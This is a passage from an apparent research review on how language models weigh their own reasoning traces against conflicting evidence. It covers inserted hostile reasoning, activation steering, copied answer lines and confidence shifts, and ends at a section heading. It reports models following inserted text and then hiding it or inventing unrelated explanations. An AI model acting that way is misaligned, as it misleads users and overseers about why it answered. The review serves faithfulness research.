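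The pattern also does not hold consistently across models or questions. Qwen3-235B treated the two kinds of reason almost identically, and Qwen3-8B showed only a small difference. DeepSeek-R1's results varied widely between questions, with standard deviations above 30 points for both kinds of reason.

The default item also appeared more often in longer lists. In a smaller test with ten questions per list length, it appeared in 12% of five-item lists and 27% of eight-item lists after an extreme reason, and in 35% and 48% after a plausible one. A longer list has more room for an item the model still favors, so the answer format accounts for part of the inserted text's apparent weight.

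### Whether models name the inserted reasoning

Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left out the default item. An explanation counted as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision. When the inserted reason was extreme, Qwen3-235B disclosed it 17.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 5.1% and Qwen3-8B 1.0%. When the reason was plausible, the rates for the same three models were 70.9%, 35.3% and 14.2%. When the models did not disclose the reason, they often gave an unrelated explanation, such as having wanted to cover a variety of scientific fields.

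The paper is inconsistent about when models were asked this question. In one passage, they were asked only when the item was missing, but in another they were asked after all 30,000 answers with inserted reasoning. In the second case, some models had to explain an omission that had not happened, which would lower their disclosure rates. After plausible reasons, DeepSeek-R1 left out the default item in 56.4% of its answers. If all the disclosures came from those answers, its disclosure rate among real omissions would be about 63% instead of 35%. For extreme reasons, the same correction would raise its rate only from 5.1% to about 7%.

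Disclosure is also a poor guide to how much the text influenced the model. Qwen3-235B omitted the default item about equally often after both kinds of reason, but it was four times as likely to disclose the plausible ones. A researcher who relied on the model's explanations would conclude that the plausible reasons had influenced it far more.

### A changed belief about the request

The list questions did not put the trace in direct conflict with the request, because the user never asked for Einstein. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, created a conflict with the request itself by changing the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, without editing the written prompt or trace.

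In one example, the user asks for a haiku about a cellphone. Ou records the model's activations as it prepares to write a haiku about a quark, removes a component shared across prompts, and adds the rest to the activations at the end of the cellphone prompt. The model then writes its reasoning and answer without further interference. Ou tested each of six open models, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters, on eight such pairs of topics.

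When Ou asked the models to quote the request back, they gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Four models produced haikus that Ou could score reliably, and 95 of their 96 haikus were about the injected topic. The effect was specific to that topic. In one model, words for a topic had an average probability of 0.84 during the answer when Ou injected that topic, compared with 0.05 when Ou injected a different one.

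Ou then added written warnings to the prompt. One was vague, one was an instruction to reread the request, and one named the true topic. After any of these warnings, only 3 to 4% of haikus were about the true topic alone, while 5 to 13% mentioned both topics. The models still discussed the discrepancy in many traces. One 7-billion-parameter model invented a story about the user in 29% of its warned traces, for instance that the user had made a mistake and corrected it.

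The warning usually overrode a written request, although it had not overridden the altered activations. Ou gave the same 7-billion-parameter model an ordinary prompt asking for the second topic, left its activations unchanged, and kept the warning that named the first. The model followed the warning in 6 of 8 cases. Eight cases on one small model are weak evidence for a general ranking of these three influences.

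Ou describes the change as a false belief about the request but acknowledges that it may be closer to a misreading of the prompt. Either way, the trace and the answer agreed because the same alteration had shaped both, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer depended on the trace. To test that, researchers would have to change the trace separately, as Hao and colleagues did.

### What list questions can show about weight

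A list question is a good way to show that written reasoning can change an answer, because the model has a strong default answer, any change is easy to see, and omitting one item still leaves a good list. That last feature also makes the default easy to abandon, since nothing in the question contradicts a list without Einstein. A wrong total in an arithmetic problem, by contrast, conflicts with the numbers the user supplied. This may be why the models in Phan and colleagues so often recovered from inserted errors while those in Hao and colleagues mostly complied. The inserted texts also differed, since Phan and colleagues inserted a mistaken step and Hao and colleagues inserted a decision about the answer.

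The fall in inclusion also does not separate the trace's effect from the prior's. The models wrote their baseline lists after ordinary reasoning, which presumably supported the default item, so the fall combines the loss of that support with the influence of the inserted text. A third set of lists, written with reasoning turned off, would show how often the models include the default item from the prior alone.

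Even then, the result would show only the size of one effect. Measuring the weight a model gives its reasoning also requires changing a competing source of evidence. The researchers could do this in the same format by having the user ask for Einstein in half the trials, and pairing trials with and without that request with inserted reasoning for and against including him. They could also insert reasoning in favor of a scientist whom models rarely name, to test whether inserted reasoning can add an unlikely item as easily as it removes a likely one.

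List questions can't show whether a model gives its trace too much weight. That depends on how often the trace and the competing evidence are right, and no list of the greatest scientists is right or wrong. A model that drops Einstein because of a stated hatred of humans has clearly followed a bad reason, but its list may be as defensible as the one it would otherwise have written.

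## Whether it matters that the model wrote the reasoning itself

A model's "own reasoning" can refer to authorship (the model generated the text), placement (the text is where the model's reasoning normally goes) or labeling (the prompt describes the text as the model's). In ordinary use all three coincide, but experiments often change one without the others. The text about Einstein that Hao and colleagues inserted was only partly the model's own reasoning, because they wrote it themselves but put it in the thinking block and phrased it in the model's voice. Lanham and colleagues planted errors that changed the authorship of one sentence but kept its placement. Li and colleagues changed the placement of text the model had written when they compared continuation with a separate answer call.

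Authorship affects a model's answer only because different writers produce different text. A model computes its probabilities from the text in its context, so the same context gives the same probabilities whether the model generated a passage or a researcher pasted it in. A model's own trace is likely, for example, to use phrasing to which the model assigns high probability and to contain mistakes that the model would make again. An experiment on authorship therefore compares different texts, which can also differ in length, accuracy and how plainly they state a conclusion.

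### A design that varies each one separately

A researcher could have models A and B each write a trace from both versions of a document, and keep only the questions on which their traces reach the same conclusions. Each trace goes in either the thinking block or the user's message. It is unlabeled, attributed to the model reading it, or attributed to another model, and these attributions can be false. Two authors, two placements and three labeling conditions give 12 arrangements. A crossed design pairs each version of the document with each of the author's two traces, so it needs four answers per arrangement, or 48 per question. The instructions and the order of the inputs have to stay fixed. The thinking block comes after the user's message, so a trace placed in the message has to come after the document.

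Each model should read both its own traces and the other model's, because a model may seem to favor its own traces when they are just more persuasive. Suppose models A and B both write traces. When A is the reader, A's traces shift its log-odds by 3.0 and B's shift them by 2.4, so A's traces have an advantage of 0.6. When B is the reader, A's traces shift its log-odds by 2.8 and B's shift them by 2.6, so A's traces have an advantage of 0.2. The average of the two advantages, 0.4, is how much more persuasive A's traces are in general. Half the difference between the two advantages, 0.2, is the effect of reading one's own text.

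### Passages and traces by different writers

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan et al., 2024) is an early test of authorship that uses background passages instead of reasoning traces. The researchers gave each model a question with two passages of similar length in random order, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a language model. They kept only questions for which exactly one passage led to the correct answer. On NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4 answered 91.3% correctly when the right answer came from its own passage, but only 17.7% when it came from the retrieved one.

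A generated passage often contains the answer the model would give without it, which could explain this preference. Tan and colleagues therefore selected questions for which the model's answer without a passage differed from its answer with either passage. The table covers the cases in which the retrieved passage led to the correct answer. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions.

| Reader | Writer of generated passage | Followed generated, NaturalQuestions | Followed retrieved, NaturalQuestions | Followed generated, TriviaQA | Followed retrieved, TriviaQA |
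|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 67.8% | 12.9% | 72.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama2-13b | 67.2% | 15.3% | 70.2% | 16.4% |
| Llama2-13b | GPT-3.5 | 62.4% | 26.8% | 61.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama2-13b | Llama2-13b | 69.9% | 18.7% | 72.6% | 17.8% |

By the calculation for models A and B, a model followed the generated passage about 4 percentage points more often on NaturalQuestions and 6 points more often on TriviaQA when it had written the passage itself. This small effect is uncertain because each pair of reader and writer had a different set of questions. Models preferred generated passages to retrieved ones by at least 35 points, whichever model had written the generated passages.

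Tan and colleagues attribute much of models' preference for generated passages over retrieved ones to similarity with the question. On TriviaQA, a standard measure of word overlap with the question averaged 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones, and the preference was stronger where the difference in similarity was larger. This evidence is correlational. They tried to vary similarity directly, but models struggled to write passages that answered a question without resembling it.

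The researchers had more success testing completeness. Retrieval systems cut articles into pieces of about 100 words, often mid-thought. When the researchers cut longer generated passages to the same length, Llama2-13b's preference for them weakened. Among its NaturalQuestions answers that matched either passage, the share that matched the generated one fell from about 80% to 63%. Traces usually restate the question and argue through to a conclusion, so they may have both advantages over a document, even if the model gives no special weight to its own writing. The study's models date from 2023, and newer ones may respond differently.

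Models can also make good use of reasoning by other models. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, put reasoning traces from three stronger models where four weaker models would normally write their own. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the weaker models solved 16 to 46% of the problems with their own reasoning, while the stronger ones solved 70 to 84%. With a complete trace from a stronger model, the weaker models came within 0.2 points of that model's accuracy on average. The gap was 0.5 points on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 3.6 points on logic puzzles.

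To see what the weaker models were using, Cheng and colleagues split each trace into ten parts and revealed them one at a time. When a weaker model had to answer immediately, 94.5% of its first correct answers on AIME came only after the correct answer appeared in the visible text. When it could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point, so an unfinished trace still helped. On the knowledge questions, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer even when the model had to answer immediately, probably because the weaker models already knew it.

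These results measure how much the traces contributed to the answers. They don't measure how much weight the models give the traces when other evidence disagrees, because no document contradicted them. The prompt also encouraged the models to use the traces, since it called for a final answer "based on the reasoning so far."

### Moving the same trace out of the thinking block

Li and colleagues' variants of the separate answer call give some evidence on placement and labeling. The middle column below shows how much evidence-following rose when the researchers moved the trace from the thinking block to the user's message, with the passages first in both cases. The last column shows the rise when they also labeled a trace in the user's message as the model's own earlier reasoning, with the passages last.

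| Model and questions | Moving the trace to the user's message | Labeling the trace as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 46.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 24.2 points | 3.8 points |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.7 points | 6.1 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 30.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 13.4 points | 7.0 points |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 2.8 points | 7.7 points |

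The new instruction asked only for a short answer. If it also favored the passages, the figures for moving the trace are upper estimates of the effect of placement. Placement may therefore matter a great deal for gpt-oss-20b but very little for Qwen3-14B on MuSiQue.

In a case study of one question, Hao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents. They put the same hostile text about excluding Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the thinking block. The model left Lincoln out each time, so the comparison can't show which placement gave the text the most weight.

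DeepSeek-R1 described the inserted text differently depending on where it was placed. The text stated that leaving Lincoln out was the model's own decision and not the user's request. Despite this statement, when the text was in the user's message, the model treated the omission as the user's request and later gave that as the reason. When the text was in the thinking block, the model adopted the decision in the first person, then told the user that the list had emphasized other kinds of importance. When it was in the system prompt, the model attributed the decision to the assistant's private notes in its reasoning and also gave the user an unrelated explanation.

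### Labels and earlier answers

In Li and colleagues' experiment, labeling a reasoning trace as the model's own work slightly reduced reliance on it, since evidence-following rose in all six comparisons. Labeling the trace as another model's work changed evidence-following by −1.4 to +10.2 points, a similar range. Either label may mainly remind the model that the trace is separate from the current evidence.

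*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025; later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) reports a much larger effect of attribution on answers given without reasoning. In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two answers, rescaled to match its accuracy.

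A second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx." The prompt also gave advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. After opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time when the answer was hidden, but only 39.2% when it was visible. This comparison is possible only with a model, because a person would remember the hidden answer.

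With no advice, seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence to 21 points above the ideal level on average. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right. The visible answer should have had no effect, because the model could work out everything in it again from the same knowledge.

An ideal observer combines its first answer with the advice using Bayes' rule. If it is 80% confident, its odds of being right are 4 to 1. Opposing advice from a source that is right 70% of the time multiplies those odds by 3/7, which lowers its confidence to 63%. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's after opposing advice, but rose only 1.095 times as far after supporting advice. A drop 2.58 times as large in this example would lower confidence from 80% to about 37%, enough to reverse the answer.

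An ideal observer switches its answer only when the opposing adviser's accuracy is higher than the observer's confidence in that answer. With a 60% accurate adviser, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above about 92%. Even when the adviser was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched most answers in which it had less than 77% confidence.

Showing Gemma its first answer hid much of this overreaction, because the model's tendency to stick with that answer partly canceled out its oversensitivity to criticism. After opposing advice, its average confidence was 30 points below the ideal when the answer was hidden, but only 8.6 points above it when the answer was visible. A researcher who looked only at final confidence in the visible condition might have concluded that Gemma was weighing the advice almost correctly. The ratios also depend on how confidence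 is measured. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that confidence stated in words is not interchangeable with confidence calculated from probabilities.

Gemma's attachment to its visible answer disappeared when the researchers told it that the answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. In the main experiment, the rates across all types of advice were 13.1% and 32.5%. A general preference for text in the prompt over stored knowledge can't explain the attachment, because it persisted with fictional cities, for which the prompt listed all the latitudes. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

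Attribution may have mattered here and not in Li and colleagues' experiment because the text appeared in different places. Gemma's earlier answer appeared as its own previous turn in the conversation unless it was attributed to another model. Li and colleagues pasted a trace into a user's message and used a label to present it as the model's own. A sentence in a user's message may be too weak to make a model treat text as its own, as it was in the question about presidents. But the models and tasks also differed, and a short answer may work differently from a trace. Researchers could test this explanation by attributing a trace in the thinking block to another model.

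### Inserted traces that the model would seldom write

An inserted trace can be text that the model would almost never produce. For example, DeepSeek-R1 does not normally write in capital letters that it hates humans. The model could give such a passage more weight than its ordinary reasoning because the command is so forceful, or less because it detects that something is wrong.

Less extreme edits can also change the result. In one test, Li and colleagues replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Four sizes of Qwen3 gave the inserted title in 27.5 to 41.8% of cases. When the same models received complete traces they had written from the other version of the evidence, with distractors present, they followed the trace in 65.8 to 83.5% of conflicts. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but a title can be the wrong kind of answer, and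 the steps around it may still support the original answer. A researcher who used only the first kind of edit could have concluded that these models relied on their traces about half as much as they did in the test with complete traces.

Kumaran and colleagues found a similar contrast when Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even. It changed its real earlier answer 8.8% of the time, but when the researchers had substituted a wrong answer, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time. They reasonably take this as evidence that Gemma was not simply copying the earlier answer. The result also shows why substituted answers are a poor way to estimate the weight of real ones, since a model that can solve the problem has an unusually strong reason to reject a wrong substitute.

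Traces generated from altered evidence avoid much of this problem, because the model writes the whole argument and its steps support the conclusion. The researcher still has to check that the altered evidence didn't produce unusual reasoning. One way is to compare the trace's average log-probability per token under the model with that of the model's ordinary traces. The researcher should calculate this using the evidence from which the model wrote the trace, because a conclusion that contradicts the current evidence may look improbable under that evidence even if the reasoning was typical.

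Researchers can also put an unedited trace back in its original context and check whether the model gives the same answer. When Li and colleagues reran the answer stage for two Qwen3 models with the same traces and evidence, 93.5 to 98.7% of the answers were identical, even though the software always took the most probable token. Overall accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. A few changed answers after an edit are therefore weak evidence that the edit mattered. Lanham and colleagues' rewording test is another useful control. If rewording a trace changes the answers about as much as changing its conclusion does, the conflict test measures a reaction to the wording.

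The most realistic comparison uses wrong traces that the model wrote without interference. The prior is often wrong on the same questions, so a researcher would have to match these traces with inserted ones on the strength and direction of the prior. If the model then follows both kinds equally often, the weight measured with inserted traces probably also applies to the model's ordinary mistakes.

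## Separating the reasoning steps from the stated conclusion

A reasoning trace usually ends by stating its answer. A model can copy that answer and ignore every step before it, and its final answers will still follow the trace perfectly.

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 12 pencils. A model's trace reads "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 12 = 24. The answer is 24." A researcher changes only the last sentence to "The answer is 31," and the model answers 31. The usual formulas would assign the trace a large weight, but the steps still lead to 24, so the whole effect came from the last sentence.

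Damaging a step can mislead in the opposite direction. If the researcher changes 36 to 46 in the first step and leaves "The answer is 24" in place, a model that copies the stated answer will still answer 24. The researcher may conclude that the multiplication was irrelevant, although the model originally needed it to reach 24.

### Removing the answer line

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested for this kind of copying in open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Most tests used worked solutions to school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Each solution ends with a line such as "The answer is 24." Garcia divided each solution into thirds and altered the steps in one third by swapping operations and adding one to numbers. The model then read the question and the altered solution, with or without the answer line, and gave an answer. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B.

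| Part of the solution altered | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Final third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

Most of the loss from altering the final third of the reasoning clearly came from the answer line. With that line present, altering the final third lowered the score by 76 points, and altering the other parts had no effect. Without it, altering the final third lowered the score by only 4 points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2), and altering the middle third lowered it slightly more. A researcher who tested only with the answer line present might wrongly conclude that the important calculations happen at the end.

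The result also held for competition mathematics. Garcia tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. When solutions stated their answers at the end, altering the final third lowered the model's score from 69% to 6%. Without the stated answers, the same alteration lowered it only from 54% to 51%.

Garcia also wrote 60 problems whose solutions gave the key quantities at the start and didn't restate the answer at the end. On these, the score of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 80% to 3% when the first third of the solution was wrong, but only to 70% when the final third was wrong. The part of a trace most sensitive to errors therefore depends on how its author laid it out.

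### Crossing the steps with the answer line

Garcia then varied the steps and the answer line separately, using 300 problems per combination for Qwen 2.5-3B and 150 for Qwen3-8B. In the table, "copied" means the model gave the wrong answer stated in the answer line.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B correct | Qwen 2.5-3B copied | Qwen3-8B correct | Qwen3-8B copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | – | 100% | – |
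| Wrong | Correct | 95% | – | 98.7% | – |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 56% | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 95% | 4.7% | 92.0% |

In Garcia's results, the answer line was a stronger cue than the steps, but the steps also had considerable influence. When the answer line was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy by 38 points for Qwen 2.5-3B and 31 for Qwen3-8B, and shifted the log-odds between the correct answer and the stated wrong one by about 3.5 and 2.4. Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the steps, because wrong steps lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 points when the answer line was correct. But accuracy was near its ceiling in those cases, which hides any effect of the steps.

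Even this influence may involve some copying. In the pencil example, 24 appears in both the subtraction and the answer line, so a model that rejects "The answer is 31" may have redone the subtraction or copied the 24 from that step.

The wrong steps were also just damaged arithmetic that did not lead to the wrong answer in the answer line. A fully crossed design would need steps that support each answer. In the pencil problem, a researcher could change the number sold to 5, have the model write steps that lead to 31, and then pair those steps with either answer line. This would measure how much weight the model gives the steps relative to the stated conclusion, rather than how well it copes with bad arithmetic.

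### Correct steps with a wrong answer line

In the main conflict test, Garcia kept the correct steps and changed only the answer line. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the stated wrong answer 100% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B gave it 1% of the time, but the 7B model saw a different version of the test, with more strongly worded answer lines. The 7B model also often put a minus sign in front of its answers, and Garcia ignored the sign when scoring. When only exact matches counted, the model gave the stated wrong answer 30% of the time. It never gave the correct answer under either scoring rule.

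The next table separates the two versions.

| Model | Wording of the answer line | Problems | Copied | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Standard | 100 | 59% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | Standard | 100 | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Standard | 100 | 1% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Standard | 100 | 98% | 2% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Standard | 100 | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Stronger | 200 | 100% | 0% |
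| Mistral-7B | Stronger | 500 | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Stronger | 100 | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | Stronger | 200 | 48% | 52% |

With the standard wording, copying among the Qwen 2.5 models fell from 59% to 6% to 1% as size increased. With only 100 problems per model, the difference between 6% and 1% could be chance, but the drop from 59% is too large for that. But size is not the only factor. Qwen3-14B copied 48% of the stronger answer lines, while Qwen 2.5-14B copied 17.5% in an earlier run with the same wording.

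Qwen 2.5-7B could follow the steps, so inability doesn't explain the copying. When Garcia removed the answer line from the more strongly worded set, the model gave the correct number 99% of the time, disregarding whether the number was positive or negative. Instruction training doesn't explain the copying either, since the version of the model without it copied more, at 90% with the standard wording.

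Qwen 2.5-7B copied the wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a header above the question. As a further control, Garcia replaced the wrong answer line with a neutral sentence, and copying fell to zero. This result is little evidence about the effect of position, because the text no longer contained the wrong answer.

The effect also appeared outside arithmetic. On 150 commonsense questions with answers in words, Qwen 2.5-3B copied the wrong conclusion 76% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-7B did so 66% of the time.

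### How far Garcia's results apply

Most of these solutions came with the benchmark, so they are an imperfect substitute for traces that the models wrote themselves. To check whether this mattered, Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B solve 300 problems, kept the 147 correct solutions, and added wrong answer lines to them. The model copied the wrong answer in 69% of these solutions, compared with 63% of the benchmark solutions, a difference that could easily be chance. Authorship therefore probably doesn't explain the copying in that model, but Garcia didn't run the check on larger ones. Garcia also still inserted the answer lines, which contradicted the model's own work.

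Qwen 2.5-32B seems to resist the wrong answer line by using the reasoning steps. It could solve 30% of the problems from the question alone, which would help it reject a wrong answer without reading the steps, but on the other 70 problems it copied the wrong answer only once and was correct 93% of the time.

The wording of the replacement text also affected accuracy. In some tests, Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then gave 94 of its 100 answers the wrong sign, and Phi-3-mini did so for 58. A more neutral sentence raised Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy from 6% to 27%, still below the 61% it scored with the answer line. With the neutral sentence, damaging the final third of the solution raised accuracy from 27% to 39%.

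To get around this, Garcia looked only at the 76 of 300 problems that Qwen 2.5-7B solved both with and without the answer line. On these, altering the final third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and 11 points without it. Because the 76 problems were selected this way, this difference may not hold for the rest. In another check, three neutral replacement sentences gave accuracies of 61%, 70% and 75%, so researchers should try several before drawing conclusions.

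Garcia argues that earlier studies may have mistaken where the answer is stated for where it is computed. This criticism applies less directly to Lanham and colleagues' planted-error tests, because their model wrote the rest of the trace itself and could change the conclusion, whereas Garcia left the rest of the solution in place. The weakness was also partly known already, since *Process or Result?* (2025) had reported that manipulated endings can lead reasoning models to ignore correct steps.

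Qwen 2.5-3B evidently needed its reasoning steps to reach a conclusion, even if it later only copies that conclusion. Garcia stopped the model after each step of its own solutions and asked for an answer immediately. Its accuracy was 2% after the first step, 14% after the second and 27% after the third, compared with 56% when it finished.

### Three controls

Garcia proposes three controls for any study that damages parts of a trace. The first is a question-only baseline, which checks that the model is significantly more accurate with the trace than without it. This is a minimum, because a model can pass and still answer many questions correctly without the trace. Qwen 2.5-32B passed easily, scoring 96% with the solutions and 30% without them, but its answers to that 30% of questions reveal little about how it uses a trace. Researchers should also report results that exclude those questions,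 as Garcia did for this model.

The second control is to check where the trace states its answer. This is easy for benchmark solutions with a fixed last line, but models' own traces may state an answer early, doubt it, and state it again. Cheng and colleagues used a language model judge to find the earliest of a trace's ten segments that contained the complete correct answer. They told the judge not to solve the problem, infer an unstated answer, or piece one together from separate steps. A conflict test would need the same search for the rival answer, since a model could copy that answer from an early segment too.

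The third is to damage the beginning, middle and end of the trace separately, because a test at one position can't distinguish a step that matters from a place where the answer is written. Garcia recommends repeating all three with the answer line removed. If the most sensitive position changes, the original result came from the answer line. Comparisons between positions are still rough, since raising a number by one may ruin one step and barely affect another.

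### The final line in factual questions

Li and colleagues used factual questions to separate the final line of the reasoning trace from the rest. They changed only the text in the thinking block and had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B answer by continuation, with all the passages available. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Text in the thinking block | Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue |
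|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 48.0% | 53.1% | 29.9% | 35.9% |
| Final line only | 46.0% | 52.2% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| Trace without its final line | 42.1% | 50.2% | 21.4% | 32.2% |
| No trace | 41.8% | 43.7% | 18.2% | 25.6% |
| Trace from another question | 7.2% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The final line alone scored within 2.0 points of the full trace in every case. Li and colleagues infer that the models rely mainly on the stated conclusion. That fits the results for Qwen3-4B, where the steps without the final line added only 0.3 points on HotpotQA and 3.2 on MuSiQue.

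It fits Qwen3-14B, the larger model, less well. Without the final line, its traces still provided about two thirds of their full benefit, while the final line alone provided nearly 90%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the steps and the final line contain much of the same information. Some steps may also have stated the answer before the final line, and removing only that line would have left those mentions in place.

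The models also benefited from text that contained no argument. Li and colleagues replaced the trace with sentences from the supporting paragraphs, cut to the same length. Accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of its level with the full trace on HotpotQA and rose by 2.2 to 2.7 points on MuSiQue. But the researchers used the benchmark labels to select these sentences, and a model would have to find them itself.

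The models did much worse with a reasoning trace from another question than with no trace, even though the passages with the answer were still in the prompt. They probably repeated the trace's conclusions, which had nothing to do with the question.

Wrong conclusions also had a large effect, much larger than the loss of a relevant step. When Li and colleagues replaced the correct answers in traces with irrelevant titles, 39.9 to 63.6% of the four Qwen3 models' previously correct answers became wrong. Deleting the step closest to the supporting evidence made only 5.4 to 16.3% wrong, and rewording the trace made fewer than 5% wrong.

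### Bare conclusions and argued conclusions

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) ended each reasoning trace with either a bare statement that a wrong option was the best answer or a short, plausible argument for that option, written by GPT-4o-mini. They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 88 questions about global facts. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote the traces for the main results.

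Six open models then answered in two ways, immediately and after writing an explanation. The table shows how often they chose the inserted option on the science questions. The R1-Distill models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Model | Bare, immediate | Argued, immediate | Bare, after explanation | Argued, after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 76.8% | 39.1% | 23.1% | 19.7% |
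| R1-Distill 8B | 71.9% | 33.5% | 41.5% | 27.2% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 46.7% | 60.2% | 24.3% | 54.3% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 40.5% | 62.6% | 17.4% | 42.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 11.7% | 27.7% | 17.3% | 21.5% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 23.6% | 53.6% | 14.5% | 28.1% |

When the two smallest models had to answer immediately, they followed statements without reasoning about twice as often as arguments. The four larger models followed arguments more often. The larger models' answers seem to have depended on whether the text gave a reason for its conclusion, while the smaller models mostly repeated the last answer in the text.

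Models usually agreed with the inserted conclusion less often when they wrote an explanation before answering. Writing an explanation lets a model work through the problem again, and some models wrote long ones. QwQ-32B wrote about 1,100 tokens on average before answering the science questions. Tests that require an immediate answer may therefore overestimate the weight that a system gives to the inserted conclusion if it normally explains its answer first.

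Skywork-OR1-32B is R1-Distill 32B trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. It chose the inserted option less often than R1-Distill 32B in all four conditions. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to stronger internal preferences. But the inserted option was always wrong, so the extra training may also have made the model better at recognizing wrong answers.

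A weak model would sometimes have chosen the inserted option even if it had not been inserted, and the researchers did not subtract this baseline from their figures. They also left the original conclusion in the trace and added the new one after it, so a model that rejected the new conclusion may have used the reasoning steps or may have copied the original conclusion.

In a second experiment, Xiong and colleagues tested whether steps affect the conclusion while a model is still writing its trace. They inserted a step that reassigned the letters of the answer options or changed the content of one option, then let the model continue. A consistent model would either openly reject the change and keep its conclusion, or accept the change and revise its conclusion to match. On the science questions, the models did one or the other in 46 to 58% of cases on average. QwQ-32B, for example, failed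 in one case by reading a list with shifted letters and continuing to use the old letters without comment. So a trace can contain steps that don't affect the conclusion, even when the model writes the continuation itself.

### Why size helped more in arithmetic

Larger models were far better at rejecting Garcia's wrong answer lines, but only somewhat better at following the current passages when these conflicted with an old trace. They were also only slightly better at resisting inserted titles. Qwen3-4B repeated the inserted title in 29.6% of HotpotQA cases and Qwen3-32B in 27.5%. On MuSiQue, the rates were 35.6% and 30.5%.

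The most likely reason is where the contradiction appears. In Garcia's test, a wrong answer line contradicts the steps just above it, and a model that can do the arithmetic can tell which is wrong. In a trace written from an edited passage, the steps support the conclusion, and only the passages contradict the trace. A stronger model may understand both and still have no way to tell that the trace is outdated. The inserted titles replaced every mention of the correct answer, so those traces were also internally consistent, although a title was often the wrong kind of answer.

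The results on supported and unsupported conclusions fit this explanation. The larger models followed unsupported conclusions less often than the smaller ones, but most followed supported conclusions more often. An old trace supports its conclusion with reasoning, so a model that has become better at checking arguments may accept it just as readily.

The results may differ partly because of which models each study tested. Garcia found the steepest decline among Qwen 2.5 models, while Li and colleagues compared sizes only within Qwen3. In Garcia's tests of Qwen3, copying fell much less steeply, from 73% at 8 billion parameters to 48% at 14 billion.

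Researchers could test the explanation with arithmetic alone by changing one number in a problem, having models of several sizes write a complete trace for the altered version, and then restoring the original number before asking for an answer. The trace would be consistent but outdated, as in the experiments with passages. If larger models still rejected it far more often than small ones, their advantage would come from skill at arithmetic, not from noticing a contradiction within the trace.

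## Varying how reliable the reasoning and the evidence are

Suppose two models each follow the trace in 70% of conflicts. The first follows reliable and unreliable traces equally often, while the second follows reliable traces 90% of the time and unreliable ones 50% of the time. Only the second adjusts its trust to the quality of the reasoning, but the overall rate doesn't show this difference. It also doesn't show whether 70% is too high, because that depends on how often the trace and the evidence are right.

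Most tests on traces have measured this rate without varying the accuracy of either source in a controlled way. Ernst and Banks varied the accuracy of sight by adding visual noise in steps. Researchers have started running similar tests on language models, though mostly with sources other than traces.

### Measuring weight in coin tosses

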